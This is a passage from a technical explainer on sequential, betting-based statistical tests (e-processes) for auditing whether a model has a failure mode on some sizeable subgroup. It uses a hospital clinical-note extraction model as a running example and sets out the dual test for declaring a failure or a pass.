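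The table assumes that the model's answers vary, so that each input in the bad 2% has a 40% chance of a right answer. Many models give the same answer every time they receive the same input. If the grade is also always the same, v(x) is either 0 or 1, and the wrongly answered inputs form a subgroup with an accuracy of zero. The first model in the table gets 6.1% of inputs wrong, so if its answers never varied, its worst subgroup at ε = 0.05 would have an accuracy of 0% instead of 73%.

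A model of this kind satisfies the null only if its overall error rate is at most ε × (1 − q), which is 0.75% with the hospital's thresholds. Even a model with 99% accuracy and randomly scattered errors would violate it, because some set of 5% of the notes contains all the errors and so has an accuracy of only 80%. Nobody could find that set without grading the notes first. The null, taken literally, is therefore false for almost any repeatable model, and rejecting it would be correct but not very interesting.

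Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, discuss the same difficulty for algorithms that predict probabilities. They imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then picks out a group of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked these people's potential, or they may just have been lucky. Protecting every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore protect only groups in a specified collection, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree.

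Li and colleagues similarly let the evaluator choose the attributes that define subgroups, such as age, race or the length of a prompt. The hospital could decide in advance that subgroups may depend only on a note's category, length and author. Then v(x) is the average accuracy on notes that share these features, and scattered errors no longer form a subgroup. Zhou and colleagues' definition allows this because the collection of measurable sets is part of the setup. The auditor must then draw from permitted subgroups, since accuracy on a finer subgroup could be below q even if the null is true.

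### Choosing the thresholds

Zhou and colleagues suggest basing q and ε on regulations or fairness requirements, with help from experts in the field. Li and colleagues suggest basing the minimum subgroup size on a known group. In their example, a model recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the evaluator wants it to work for patients aged 50 or over in every racial group. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, so they set the minimum size at 5%, which also protects every other group at least as large.

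An evaluator who can't settle on a subgroup size can fix q and find the smallest ε at which the worst accuracy is at least q. Li and colleagues call this value of ε a certificate of robustness. For the first model in the table it is 11%, so accuracy is at least 85% on every subgroup that makes up at least 11% of inputs. For the hospital's model it is about 23%.

If there is no prior knowledge, Zhou and colleagues recommend trying a range of thresholds and checking whether the conclusions hold. The auditor has to plan for this, because errors on notes from subgroups with a prevalence of 5% are not valid evidence against the null at ε = 0.10, which allows a 5% subgroup to be below q. Notes drawn from 10% subgroups can count against the nulls at both ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.10. The auditor should also report every pair of thresholds tried, since reporting only the most striking one would repeat the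 mistake of testing the worst-looking category.

Some existing rules set thresholds for named groups. *Identity Proofing Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, requires systems that check a person's claimed identity by face or fingerprint to have an error rate for each demographic group no more than 25% worse than for the overall population. New York City's rule on hiring software, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact-ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but sets no pass mark.

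### Drawing from the whole subgroup

The null is about average accuracy over subgroups, while the auditor bets on individual answers. The null limits the chance of an error on each bet only if the auditor draws each note at random from the whole of a subgroup with prevalence at least ε. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the auditor chooses a subgroup and then draws from the population restricted to it, so an input's chance of selection is proportional to how common it is. With this sampling, if the null is true, the next answer has at least an 85% chance of being right whatever happened earlier, and a bet on an error is fair or unfavourable.

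For example, the auditor could take 10,000 ungraded notes, write a rule that defines the subgroup, check that at least 500 notes match it, and have a computer pick one of those at random. A clinician then needs to grade only that note.

If the auditor doesn't do this, the error guarantee can fail completely. Suppose a model always fails on 0.5% of inputs and has 95% accuracy on the rest. The worst subgroup with a prevalence of 5% contains the failing 0.5% and another 4.5% from the rest, so its accuracy is

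(0.005 × 0 + 0.045 × 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.855.

This is above 85%, so the null is true. But an auditor who learns to recognise the failing inputs and picks them by hand will see only errors. With the earlier bet of a tenth of the wealth on each error, every error multiplies the wealth by 1.57, so seven in a row take it to 23, and the auditor is certain to reject a true hypothesis. If the auditor instead drew at random from the whole 5% subgroup, only one draw in ten would come from the failing inputs, and the average multiplier would be slightly below 1.

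The mistake can be less obvious. An auditor may choose a legitimate 5% subgroup and then grade whichever of its notes looks most likely to fail, which amounts to drawing from a much smaller subgroup. (An appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper describes an automated auditor that usually picked the question with the lowest predicted accuracy.)

An auditor has two honest ways to test a suspicion about a small subgroup. The auditor can lower ε before starting, which changes the claim, or add other notes to the subgroup until it is large enough. If the suspicious notes make up 2% of the population, the auditor adds notes that make up another 3% of the population, and on average two in five draws from the enlarged subgroup will be suspicious notes. The first model in the table has 73% accuracy on this subgroup, so the auditor can still reject the null, but needs more notes than if every draw were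 a suspicious note.

Removing notes after grading them also causes a problem in small pools. In a pool of 400 notes, a 5% subgroup has 20 notes. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to a given note and is right on 17 of the 20, or exactly 85%. If the auditor grades five of these notes, finds all five answers right and removes them from the pool, the model is right on only 12 of the remaining 15, or 80%. A bet on an error at the original odds now favours the auditor, who could exploit this by raising the stake. Returning graded notes to the pool solves the problem, and in a large pool removing them has a negligible effect.

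### When the auditor writes the inputs

A new system may have no pool to draw from because nobody has used it yet. The auditor then has to write test inputs or have a language model generate them. According to Zhou and colleagues, the auditor would ideally know that the chosen subgroup has a prevalence of at least ε and would produce inputs from it in the same proportions as in real use. They consider the first condition plausible for an auditor with enough prior knowledge, but the second depends heavily on how well the person or language model can imitate real inputs.

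They recommend describing the results in terms of the process that produced the inputs. If the hospital's auditor generates clinical notes and rejects the null, the auditor can conclude that accuracy is below 85% on some subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the notes this generator produces. That subgroup may make up less than 5% of real notes. If the auditor doesn't reject the null, the search found no failure mode in the population of generated notes. If the generator writes notes without abbreviations or typing errors, the test will reveal little about how the model handles notes that contain them.

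An auditor can translate a rejection into a claim about real inputs if there is a limit on how far the generator distorts the population. Suppose no kind of note is more than ten times as common among generated notes as among real ones. Then a failure mode with a prevalence of 5% under the generator implies one with a prevalence of at least 0.5% in the real population, because under Li and colleagues' definition, notes drawn from the generator's subgroup count as a subpopulation making up at least 0.5% of real notes. The model that always fails on 0.5% of inputs is the extreme case, since a generator that makes those inputs ten times too common turns them into a 5% subgroup. Before a system is in use, however, the auditor can usually only guess at the size of the distortion.

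The generator also has to stay the same during the audit. If the auditor rewrites the generator's instructions after every error, the population changes each time, and no single hypothesis covers all the bets. One solution is to generate a large bank of inputs first and treat it as the population.

### Multicalibration and strong calibration

Zhou and colleagues consider research on multicalibration the closest counterpart to their null. This research is about algorithms that predict each person's probability of some outcome, such as repaying a loan. A predictor is calibrated on a subgroup if, among the members who receive a prediction of 70%, the true probabilities average about 70%, and likewise for every other prediction. It is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on every subgroup in a chosen collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a small error in each average and exempt a small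 fraction of each subgroup. They also assume that each subgroup has some minimum size, which corresponds to ε.

Calibration concerns whether the model's stated probabilities are right, while the null concerns whether its performance is good enough. If the hospital's model were right on 60% of the awkward notes and reported a 60% chance of being right on each, it would be well calibrated on these notes but still have a failure mode. A model that is right 90% of the time on every kind of note but always reports 99% would satisfy the null despite being badly calibrated.

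Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set out to repair a predictor as well as test it. Their algorithm looks for a subgroup in the collection on which the predictions are inaccurate, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. Each correction affects which groups of predictions the algorithm checks next, so it faces the same problem as an adaptive auditor, whose questions depend on earlier answers. They solve this with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much the algorithm's results depend on any single observation. The algorithm can therefore reuse one random sample, whereas the auditor in an e-process draws a new case for each bet.

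Feng and colleagues test a hypothesis that looks even more like the model's null. They call an input badly calibrated if its predicted probability differs from the true one by more than a tolerance δ. Their null is that badly calibrated inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the population.

This limits how many inputs are bad, but not how bad they are. A version for accuracy would require that at most 5% of inputs have v(x) below 85%. The first model in the table satisfies that version, because only 2% of its inputs are below 85%. It doesn't satisfy the model's null, because accuracy on those inputs is so low that it pulls the average of a 5% subgroup down to 73%. The model's null is stricter. Any model that breaks the accuracy version also breaks the model's null, because more than 5% of its inputs are below 85% and those inputs form a failure mode.

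Feng and colleagues mostly study the case where ε is zero, so that any badly calibrated group counts, however small. For larger ε, an appendix proposes considering only candidate subgroups with prevalence above ε. That seems closer to testing averages, as the model's null does. A severe error on 2% of inputs can make a larger candidate subgroup look bad, so the test could reject their stated null even when it is true.

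The procedure randomly samples cases with known outcomes and splits the sample in two. It uses one part to train several models that predict where the audited model's probabilities are too low or too high. It then sorts the other part from largest to smallest predicted error and adds up the actual errors in that order, weighted by the predicted ones. If a badly calibrated subgroup exists and the trained models have roughly located it, the running total climbs steeply and then levels off or falls. The test rejects if the peak is higher than would be likely for a model whose probabilities are off by exactly δ everywhere. With ε at zero, this keeps the Type I error below the chosen level for any sample size. A cross-validated version uses the data more efficiently but has this guarantee only in large samples.

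Feng and colleagues applied the cross-validated version to a model that predicts whether patients at a San Francisco hospital will die within a year. With a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points and audits of 4,000 to 8,000 patients, the test detected that the model underestimated risk for some subgroup. Its rejection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods they tested. Further plots suggested that the affected patients were those under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%.

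That audit could use thousands of patients because the hospital's records already contained the outcomes. The sample was random and its size was fixed in advance, unlike in an adaptive audit.

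## Betting against the claim that no failure mode exists

To test the model's null, the auditor bets before each draw that the model will get the next note wrong. Zhou and colleagues propose four e-processes built from such bets, which differ in how the auditor guesses the model's accuracy and when the betting starts.

The guess γ must be below the performance threshold q and determines the size of the bet. A right answer multiplies the wealth by γ/q, and a wrong answer multiplies it by (1 − γ)/(1 − q). Both multipliers are likelihood ratios comparing accuracy γ with accuracy q.

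### A guess fixed in advance

The simplest version, which Zhou and colleagues call LR (for likelihood ratio), uses the guess q − δ throughout. The auditor chooses the gap δ before starting. If p(Y; γ) is the probability of grade Y at accuracy γ, the wealth after t draws is

E_t = product over k = 1, …, t of p(Y_k; q − δ) / p(Y_k; q).

In the hospital example, q is 0.85, so if δ is 0.15, the guess is 0.70. A wrong answer then multiplies the wealth by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.85 = 0.824. Four errors in a row raise the wealth to 16, which is too little to reject the null, and a fifth raises it to 32, which is enough.

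To see why this is valid, suppose that the next note comes from a subgroup with accuracy V. The average of the two multipliers, weighted by their probabilities, is

expected multiplier = 1 + (q − γ)(q − V) / (q(1 − q)).

If the model's null is true, V is at least q on every subgroup the auditor may choose. Since γ is below q, the second term is zero or negative, and the expected multiplier is at most 1. This holds however the auditor chose the subgroup, so the wealth is a test supermartingale, and the auditor can switch between housing and safety without invalidating the test.

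Ramdas and Wang prove that, for one-sided hypotheses like this one, no other e-value has a higher expected logarithm if the guess is correct. The weakness of LR is that the guess may be wrong. The next table shows how the bet with a 70% guess performs at various true accuracies. As in the coin examples, the number of draws is the logarithm of 20 divided by the average growth in log wealth. (This slightly understates the average wait, because the wealth usually overshoots 20.)

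| True accuracy on the subgroup | Growth in log wealth per draw | Draws to reach 20 with a 70% guess | Draws to reach 20 with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.338 | 9 | 6 |
| 60% | 0.161 | 19 | 16 |
| 70% | 0.072 | 42 | 42 |
| 75% | 0.028 | 108 | 89 |
| 80% | −0.017 | wealth shrinks | 332 |

The auditor gains about as much from one error as they lose from 3.6 right answers, so the bet breaks even at 78% accuracy. A subgroup with accuracy between 78% and 85% is still a failure mode, but the auditor will usually lose money by betting on it. Zhou and colleagues warn that growth may be slow "if any" for subgroups between q − δ and q.

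The average wealth is misleading in this range. At an accuracy of 80%, the expected multiplier is 1.06, so the expected wealth after 100 draws is about 300. But a run with exactly 80 correct answers ends with a wealth of 0.19. The average is high because of a few very lucky runs, which most auditors would never see.

A smaller gap helps detect mild failures but slows the detection of severe ones. With δ = 0.05, the guess is 80% and the break-even accuracy rises to 83%. However, an error multiplies the wealth by only 1.33, so rejection takes 11 errors in a row instead of five. On the awkward notes, where the model is 60% accurate, the expected wait doubles from 19 draws to 38.

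The auditor's 40 notes are enough to detect a severe failure but not a mild one. With a guess of 70%, the auditor needs at least 13 errors to have a wealth of 20 or more after 40 draws. The chance of getting that many is 87% if all 40 notes are awkward, and 18% if the true accuracy is 75%. The chance of rejection is slightly higher in both cases, because wealth sometimes reaches 20 earlier and then falls below it.

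### Learning the accuracy from earlier draws

An auditor rarely knows in advance how badly the model does on a subgroup nobody has found yet. The second version, LR-UI, therefore replaces the fixed guess with an estimate γ̂ based on the earlier draws:

E_t = product over k = 1, …, t of p(Y_k; γ̂_{k−1}) / p(Y_k; q).

The subscript k − 1 means the estimate uses only the grades before draw k. γ̂ is therefore a known number when the auditor places the bet, so the earlier formula for the expected multiplier still applies. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), a paper on detecting changes in a stream of data, uses the same technique and allows any estimate that uses only past data.

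The estimate also has to stay below q. Otherwise the auditor would be betting on right answers, and a good model would increase the auditor's wealth. With an estimate of 95%, each right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.118, so after 27 right answers in a row the test would wrongly reject the claim that a perfect model has no failure mode.

The simplest estimate, the share of right answers so far, fails quickly. If the first answer is right, the estimate is 100%, which is not allowed. If it is wrong, the estimate is 0%, and the auditor loses all their money on the next right answer.

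"UI" stands for universal inference, a general method for building e-values. As Ramdas and Wang describe it, the numerator averages the probability of the data over the alternatives, and the denominator is the highest probability that any distribution in the null gives to the data. Zhou and colleagues use the flexible numerator but divide by the probability at exactly q, which makes the test stronger. The model's null allows accuracy to vary between subgroups, so the highest possible probability of a right answer is 100%. With the original denominator, a guess of 70% would multiply the wealth by 0.70 after each right answer, instead of 0.82. The multiplier for an error would still be 2.

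#### The exponentially weighted forecaster

Zhou and colleagues compute γ̂ with an algorithm called the exponentially weighted averaging forecaster. It starts from a list of candidate accuracies q_1, …, q_B, all below q, and gives each one a weight u_b. The estimate is the weighted average of the candidates. After a grade Y, the update is

new u_b = u_b × (p(Y; q_b) / p(Y; q))^λ, divided by the total so that the weights again add up to 1.

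The bracket is the multiplier that a bettor with the fixed guess q_b would have received, so a candidate gains weight when betting on it would have made a profit. The learning rate λ controls how quickly the weights change. The paper does not state the candidates or the value of λ used in its experiments.

Suppose the candidates are 40%, 60% and 80%, with equal weights, and λ is 1. The first estimate is 60%, so an error multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67. If the first answer is wrong, the weights change as follows.

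| Candidate accuracy | Weight before | Probability of an error | Weight after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1/3 | 60% | 1/2 |
| 60% | 1/3 | 40% | 1/3 |
| 80% | 1/3 | 20% | 1/6 |

The new estimate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.333 × 60% + 0.167 × 80% = 53.3%. A second error would multiply the wealth by 0.467/0.15 = 3.11, to 8.3. If the first answer had been right, the estimate would have risen to 64.4%, and the next bet would have been smaller.

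With λ = 1, the result is the same as dividing the starting money equally between three bettors who always guess 40%, 60% and 80%, respectively. After two errors, they have 16, 7.1 and 1.8 times their starting money. The average is 8.3, which equals the forecaster's wealth per unit of starting money.

The forecaster always has at least a third of the wealth of the best of the three bettors, which limits the loss from not knowing the accuracy. If the true accuracy is 60%, making up that difference takes at most about six more draws. Unlike the fixed bet, the forecaster also gains wealth on a subgroup with 80% accuracy, but it could need up to about 450 draws to reach a wealth of 20, far more than most auditors can collect.

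Both LR and LR-UI lose money while the auditor is still searching. Suppose the auditor starts with 20 notes about housing, on which the model is 95% accurate, and finds one error. The fixed bet with a 70% guess then has wealth of 0.82¹⁹ × 2, or about 0.05. The forecaster still has 0.14 because it shifted towards the cautious 80% guess.

However, that shift becomes a handicap when the auditor reaches the awkward notes. The forecaster's estimate is almost 80%, and the candidate of 60%, which is now correct, has less than 1% of the weight. If two in every five awkward notes produce errors, in the repeating order right, wrong, right, wrong, right, the fixed bet rejects after 37 awkward notes and the forecaster after 49. The fixed bet rejects sooner partly because its guess happens to be close to the truth. Without the housing notes, both would have rejected after 19 awkward notes.

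### Spreading the stake over possible starting points

The two remaining versions, SR-LR and SR-LR-UI, allow for the time an auditor may need to find a failure mode. SR stands for Shiryaev–Roberts, a method from the 1960s for detecting when a process changes. In an audit, the change occurs when the auditor starts sampling from a failure mode.

We can picture the auditor dividing the starting unit of money between envelopes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with w_j in envelope j. Just before draw j, the auditor opens envelope j and bets its contents on that draw and every later one. If E_{j:t} is the product of the multipliers from draw j to draw t, the money in the opened envelopes is

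M_t = w_1 E_{1:t} + w_2 E_{2:t} + … + w_t E_{t:t}.

SR-LR uses multipliers from the fixed guess, while SR-LR-UI uses multipliers from the estimate. Zhou and colleagues require the weights to be set in advance and to add up to 1, but their paper does not report the weights used in the experiments.

With a common set of multipliers, the auditor needs only one running total. If L_t is the multiplier from draw t, then

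M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + w_t).

This total is not a supermartingale, because new money is added at each draw and a supermartingale's expected value can never rise. Suppose there are 250 envelopes, one for each draw allowed in Zhou and colleagues' main simulations, and each holds 1/250 of a unit. If the model's accuracy is exactly 85% on every subgroup the auditor tries, the expected total is 0.004 after the first draw, 0.008 after the second, and so on.

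The total M_t is still an e-process. Adding the money in the sealed envelopes gives a larger total that starts at 1. Opening an envelope only moves money within this larger total, and each bet is fair or unfavourable under the null, so the larger total is a test supermartingale. M_t never exceeds it, so the 5% limit still applies.

The auditor could use the larger total, which is valid for the same reason and reaches 20 no later than the smaller one, although the sealed envelopes add at most 1.

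#### When spreading the stake helps

The fixed bet loses about 14% of its wealth per draw on notes with 95% accuracy, so it takes about 37 such draws to fall below 1/250 of its starting wealth. An envelope starts with that 1/250. On this comparison alone, even an envelope opened at exactly the right moment beats the fixed bet only after a long unsuccessful search.

But the neighbouring envelopes help too, because opening one slightly too early loses only a little and opening one slightly too late misses only a few profitable draws. Together they are worth about 13 envelopes opened at the right moment, which lowers the break-even point to around 20 draws.

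The table gives the number of awkward notes that each version needs to reach a wealth of 20, with the same repeating order of right and wrong answers as before. The housing notes have one error in every 20, at the tenth. The fixed guess is 70%, the candidates are 40%, 60% and 80% with λ = 1, and there are 250 equal envelopes. In the last column, each envelope has its own forecaster, which uses only the draws made since that envelope was opened.

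| Housing notes graded first | LR | LR-UI | SR-LR | SR-LR-UI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 | 39 | 39 |
| 20 | 37 | 49 | 37 | 39 |
| 40 | 54 | 72 | 37 | 39 |

The envelopes double the number of notes needed if the auditor is right from the start, but a longer search then does not increase the number of awkward notes required. That number is still high for an auditor with 40 notes in total. Once the auditor has used 20 of them on housing, none of the four versions would reject in this example.

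Separate forecasters matter here. In Zhou and colleagues' formula for SR-LR-UI, every envelope uses the same estimate, which still reflects the draws made before the envelope was opened. With a shared forecaster, an auditor who began with 20 housing notes would need 52 awkward notes instead of 39. Separate forecasters are equally valid, since each uses only past grades. They take more computing because the auditor can no longer update a single running total, but a modern computer can easily run 250 small forecasters.

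SR-LR also benefits in this table because its fixed guess of 70% is close to the true 60%. SR-LR-UI does not depend on a lucky guess, and it detected failures most often of the four methods in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

#### Choosing the weights

Equal weights require a maximum number of draws. Without one, the auditor can use weights that shrink but never reach zero, such as 1/(j(j + 1)) for draw j, which add up to 1. Half the money goes on the first draw, and only 1/462 on the twenty-first. Shin and colleagues point out that with such schemes, the delay before detection typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. With these weights, doubling the length of the search delays detection by about nine more awkward notes.

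The traditional Shiryaev–Roberts method puts a whole unit in every envelope. With the usual guess of 70%, nine right answers followed by two errors would bring the total to 21. Shin and colleagues show that a threshold of 20 on this total guarantees only that the first false alarm comes after at least 20 draws on average. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, accept this kind of guarantee for monitoring deployed systems, where the monitor can restart after an alarm. An audit that ends in a single verdict needs the stricter guarantee, so the envelopes have to share one unit.

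#### Sitting out the search

An auditor who knows when the search is still going on can avoid losses during it by guessing exactly q, which gives a multiplier of 1 for either grade and so places no bet. The auditor can grade 20 housing notes this way to learn about the model, then start betting with the whole unit intact. In the example, the awkward notes would then lead to rejection after 19 draws instead of 37 or more.

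The auditor has to make this choice before seeing the grade. The guess γ can also be a clinician's hunch about the accuracy of a new subgroup, as long as it is below q.

The envelopes are for auditors who can't tell when they have found a failure mode. For example, an automated auditor that changes its mind after every grade may never reach an obvious point to start betting. An auditor could also combine the two approaches by leaving half the money in envelopes and keeping the other half to bet once it is confident.

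#### Using several versions at once

Running all four versions and reporting whichever reaches 20 first could raise the chance of a false alarm to as much as 20%.

The auditor can instead give each version a quarter of the starting money and reject when the total reaches 20. An average of e-processes is an e-process, so the 5% limit still holds. If only one version does well, it has to multiply its quarter by 80. For the fixed bet on the awkward notes, this takes about nine more draws than betting everything on the best version. An auditor who doesn't know how the search will go may find that acceptable.

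### Scores between 0 and 1

So far each answer has been scored as right or wrong. A clinician might instead give partial credit, for example 0.5 for an extraction that finds the patient's housing problem but misses the date. The model's null hypothesis already refers to average scores, so it stays the same.

Zhou and colleagues note that their results extend to such scores. A suitable bet appears in Ramdas and Wang's book, in an example adapted from work by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas on bounded means. They test whether an average is at most some value. Turned around for an audit, their bet multiplies the wealth by

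1 + λ(q − Y),

where Y is the score and λ is now the size of the bet, not the forecaster's learning rate. The auditor chooses λ before the draw, between 0 and 1/(1 − q), which is 6.67 in the hospital example. At the upper limit a perfect score takes all the money, and beyond it the wealth could become negative. The expected multiplier is 1 + λ(q − V), which is at most 1 if the average score V is at least q. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, apart from the limits of 0 and 1.

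With λ = 1.18 and right-or-wrong grades, this is the same as the fixed bet with a 70% guess. A score of 0 multiplies the wealth by 2, and a score of 1 multiplies it by 0.82. With partial credit, a score of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.41, and a score of 0.85 leaves it unchanged. Treating a score of 0.5 as half right and half wrong in the likelihood-ratio formula is also valid, but it gives a multiplier of only 1.28.

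Finer scores can make mild failures much easier to detect. Suppose every answer on some subgroup scores exactly 0.80. With λ = 6, each answer multiplies the wealth by 1.30, and the auditor can reject after 12 draws. With right-or-wrong grades and 80% accuracy, even a correct guess needs about 332 draws, because random variation in the grades makes the small shortfall harder to detect.

But the large bet is risky if the scores vary. With λ = 6, a single perfect score multiplies the wealth by 0.10, which cancels the gains from almost nine scores of 0.80. Ramdas and Wang choose λ to maximise the expected logarithm of the wealth, which requires a guess about the whole distribution of scores, not just their average. An auditor without such a guess can spread the wealth over several values of λ, as the forecaster does with candidate accuracies.

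## The auditor's hypothesis and what it means to pass an audit

Bets against the model's null can show that a failure mode exists, but losing them doesn't show that the model has none. If the hospital's auditor grades 40 notes about housing, on which the model is 95% accurate, and finds two errors, the fixed bet with a 70% guess ends with a wealth of about 0.0025. The model's accuracy on the awkward notes doesn't affect this figure, because the auditor never graded one.

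The reciprocal of the wealth, 1/0.0025 = 400, is not an e-value against the claim that the model has a failure mode, so it can't be read as strong evidence that the model is robust. An e-value against that claim would average at most 1 when the claim is true. When an auditor grades only housing notes, the reciprocal averages more than 700 even though the claim is true.

Passing a model therefore requires rejecting a separate hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues test a claim about what this particular auditor will find, which is narrower than the claim that the model has a failure mode somewhere. Rejecting the broader claim would require showing that every sizeable subgroup is acceptable, and a few dozen notes are not enough to show that.

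### The auditor's null

Let π be the auditing strategy, meaning the rule by which past results lead to the next subgroup, and let S_t be the subgroup it selects for draw t. Nobody has to write the rule down or even know it. The auditor's null, with a budget of m draws, is

there is a draw τ, no later than m, such that V(S_t) < q for every t ≥ τ.

In words, the auditor finds a failure mode by draw m and tests only failure modes from then on, though not necessarily the same one.

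Zhou and colleagues later replace this with a simpler version, which drops τ:

V(S_t) < q for every t ≥ m.

The two versions are equivalent, so we can use the simpler one. If every subgroup from draw τ onwards is failing and τ is at most m, then every subgroup from draw m onwards is failing. Conversely, if every subgroup from draw m onwards is failing, the first version is true with τ = m. The simpler version includes draw m among the failing draws, which leaves m − 1 draws purely for searching.

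A model passes an audit when the auditor's null is rejected. The null is that the model's accuracy is below q on every subgroup the auditor tests from draw m onwards, so rejecting it implies only that the accuracy is at least q on at least one of those subgroups. Passing therefore doesn't imply that most of the tested subgroups were acceptable, and it implies nothing about subgroups the auditor never tested.

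### Why the test cannot start before draw m

Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget is used up, even after 30 right answers in a row. Before draw m, the probability of correctly rejecting the auditor's null can't exceed α, the probability allowed for wrongly rejecting it. If α is 5%, an auditor could do just as well by ignoring the notes and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

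Their proof compares two auditors. The first tests at least one acceptable subgroup from draw m onwards, so the auditor's null is false. The second makes the same choices up to draw m − 1 and then tests only failure modes, so the null is true. The two auditors' results have the same distribution before draw m, so any test rejects equally often for both before then. A valid test rejects for the second auditor at most 5% of the time, so before draw m it also rejects for the first at most 5% of the time.

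The proof needs a failure mode for the second auditor to switch to, and a robust model has none. For tests that use only the grades, as Zhou and colleagues' e-processes do, the proof can instead use a model that is always right on half of all inputs and always wrong on the other half. By mixing the two halves, the second auditor can build subgroups with any accuracy, reproduce the first auditor's pattern of grades up to draw m − 1, and then switch to failing subgroups.

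The theorem doesn't always apply to a test that also uses the subgroup each note came from. Suppose the hospital counts only combinations of 28 categories as subgroups, and m is so large that the auditor can grade 1,000 notes from each category before draw m. The results could show that all 28 categories are above 85%, in which case there is no failure mode to find and the auditor doesn't need to wait for draw m. An auditor with 40 notes has too few to do this.

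### Betting on right answers

From draw m onwards, the auditor bets against the auditor's null in the same way as against the model's null, but on right answers instead of errors. The guess is now q + δ′, where δ′ is a positive gap chosen in advance, and the wealth is

E_t = product over k = m, …, t of p(Y_k; q + δ′) / p(Y_k; q).

Before draw m it stays at 1. (The printed algorithm in Zhou and colleagues' paper starts one draw later than this formula. Either start is valid.)

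With a guess of 95%, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.85 = 1.118 and an error multiplies it by 0.05/0.15 = 0.333. By the earlier formula, the expected multiplier is less than 1 on any failing subgroup when the guess is above q. Under the auditor's null, the wealth is therefore a test supermartingale and reaches 20 with probability at most 5%.

A pass needs at least 27 right answers in a row, since 1.118²⁶ is about 18 and 1.118²⁷ is about 20.2. Each error cancels the gain from about ten right answers, so a run with one error needs 38 notes, one with two needs 49, and one with three needs 60. Five errors in a row are enough to reject the model's null with the 70% guess. Passing takes more answers because a failing subgroup can still have, say, 84% accuracy, so each right answer is only weak evidence that the subgroup isn't failing.

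The table shows roughly how many notes a pass takes, counting from draw m, when every subgroup the auditor tests has the same accuracy.

| True accuracy on the tested subgroups | Notes needed with a 95% guess | Notes needed with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | wealth shrinks | 800 |
| 90% | wealth shrinks | 275 |
| 92% | 207 | 133 |
| 95% | 59 | 59 |
| 98% | 34 | 30 |
| 100% | 27 | 19 |

The hospital's model is 92% accurate on ordinary notes, so an auditor who never looked at an awkward note would still need about 200 notes to pass it. Passing a model that only just meets the requirement takes a very large number of notes.

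The 19 in the last row is the minimum for any valid test that uses only the grades. If every tested subgroup were just under 85% accurate, 18 right answers in a row would occur 5.4% of the time, so a test that passed the model after 18 would exceed its 5% limit. Betting on 100% accuracy reaches this minimum, but a single error then loses all the money.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a version that estimates the accuracy from earlier draws, using a forecaster whose candidate accuracies are all above q. If the candidates are 90%, 95% and 99%, equally weighted, and the learning rate is 1, the model passes after 25 right answers in a row.

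The audit's result also depends on the sampling rule. If the auditor picks a failing subgroup but grades only its easiest notes, the model may answer them all correctly and pass the test in error.

### Three ways an audit can end

The dual test runs both e-processes on the same notes:

1. Set both wealths to 1, and fix q, ε, α and m.
2. Choose a subgroup with a prevalence of at least ε, draw a note from it at random, and grade the model's answer.
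3. Update the wealth against the model's null. If it has reached 1/α, stop: the auditor has found a failure mode.
4. From draw m onwards, also update the wealth against the auditor's null. If it has reached 1/α, stop: the model has passed the audit.
5. Otherwise return to step 2. If the money for grading runs out first, the audit is inconclusive.

In the next three runs, the hospital sets m at 21 and can pay for 100 notes. Both bets are fixed, with guesses of 70% and 95%. Each run starts with 20 housing notes, one of which the model gets wrong, so the wealth against the model's null is 0.05 when the second bet begins.

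| Notes from draw 21 onwards | Final wealth against the model's null | Final wealth against the auditor's null | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward notes, two errors in every five | 22.9 | below 0.000001 | Failure mode found at draw 57 |
| More housing notes, one error, at draw 30 | 0.00008 | 20.4 | Audit passed at draw 58 |
| Substance-use notes, one error in every five | 0.013 | 0.00003 | Inconclusive at draw 100 |

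In the first run, the auditor switches to the awkward notes at draw 21. The wealth against the model's null recovers its early losses by draw 40 and passes 20 at draw 57.

In the second run, the auditor stays with housing. Nine correct answers raise the wealth against the auditor's null to 2.7. The error at draw 30 cuts it to 0.9, and 28 more correct answers raise it to 20.4. The hospital's model passes, although it is still only 60% accurate on awkward notes.

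The third run uses a different model, which is 80% accurate on notes about substance use. The auditor has tested a failure mode for 80 draws, and both bets have lost wealth. The model makes too many errors to pass, but not enough for a bet on 70% accuracy to gain wealth. If the hospital finds more funding later, it can continue the test from the final wealths.

### Why two tests need no correction

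Running two tests at the 5% level usually allows up to a 10% chance of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. The probability of such an error is called the familywise error rate. *Principles in harmony* (Brannath and Kluge, 2026) defines strong control of this rate as a limit that holds whichever hypotheses are true. The simplest way to achieve it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With two tests, the threshold would rise from 20 to 40, and a pass would take at least 34 right answers in a row instead of 27.

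The dual test doesn't need this correction because its two null hypotheses can't both be true. If no failure mode exists, the auditor can't be testing one. At most one rejection can therefore be false, and the probability of a false rejection is at most 5%.

Statisticians call a general form of this argument the partitioning principle, which is to split the hypotheses into pieces that don't overlap and test each piece at the full level. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (2017) gives the same reason for leaving out the correction, which is that at most one piece can be true. According to Brannath and Kluge, Stefansson and colleagues introduced the principle in 1988 to construct confidence intervals, and Finner and Strassburger generalised it in 2002.

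The pieces in a partition normally cover every possibility. The two nulls in an audit don't, as this table shows.

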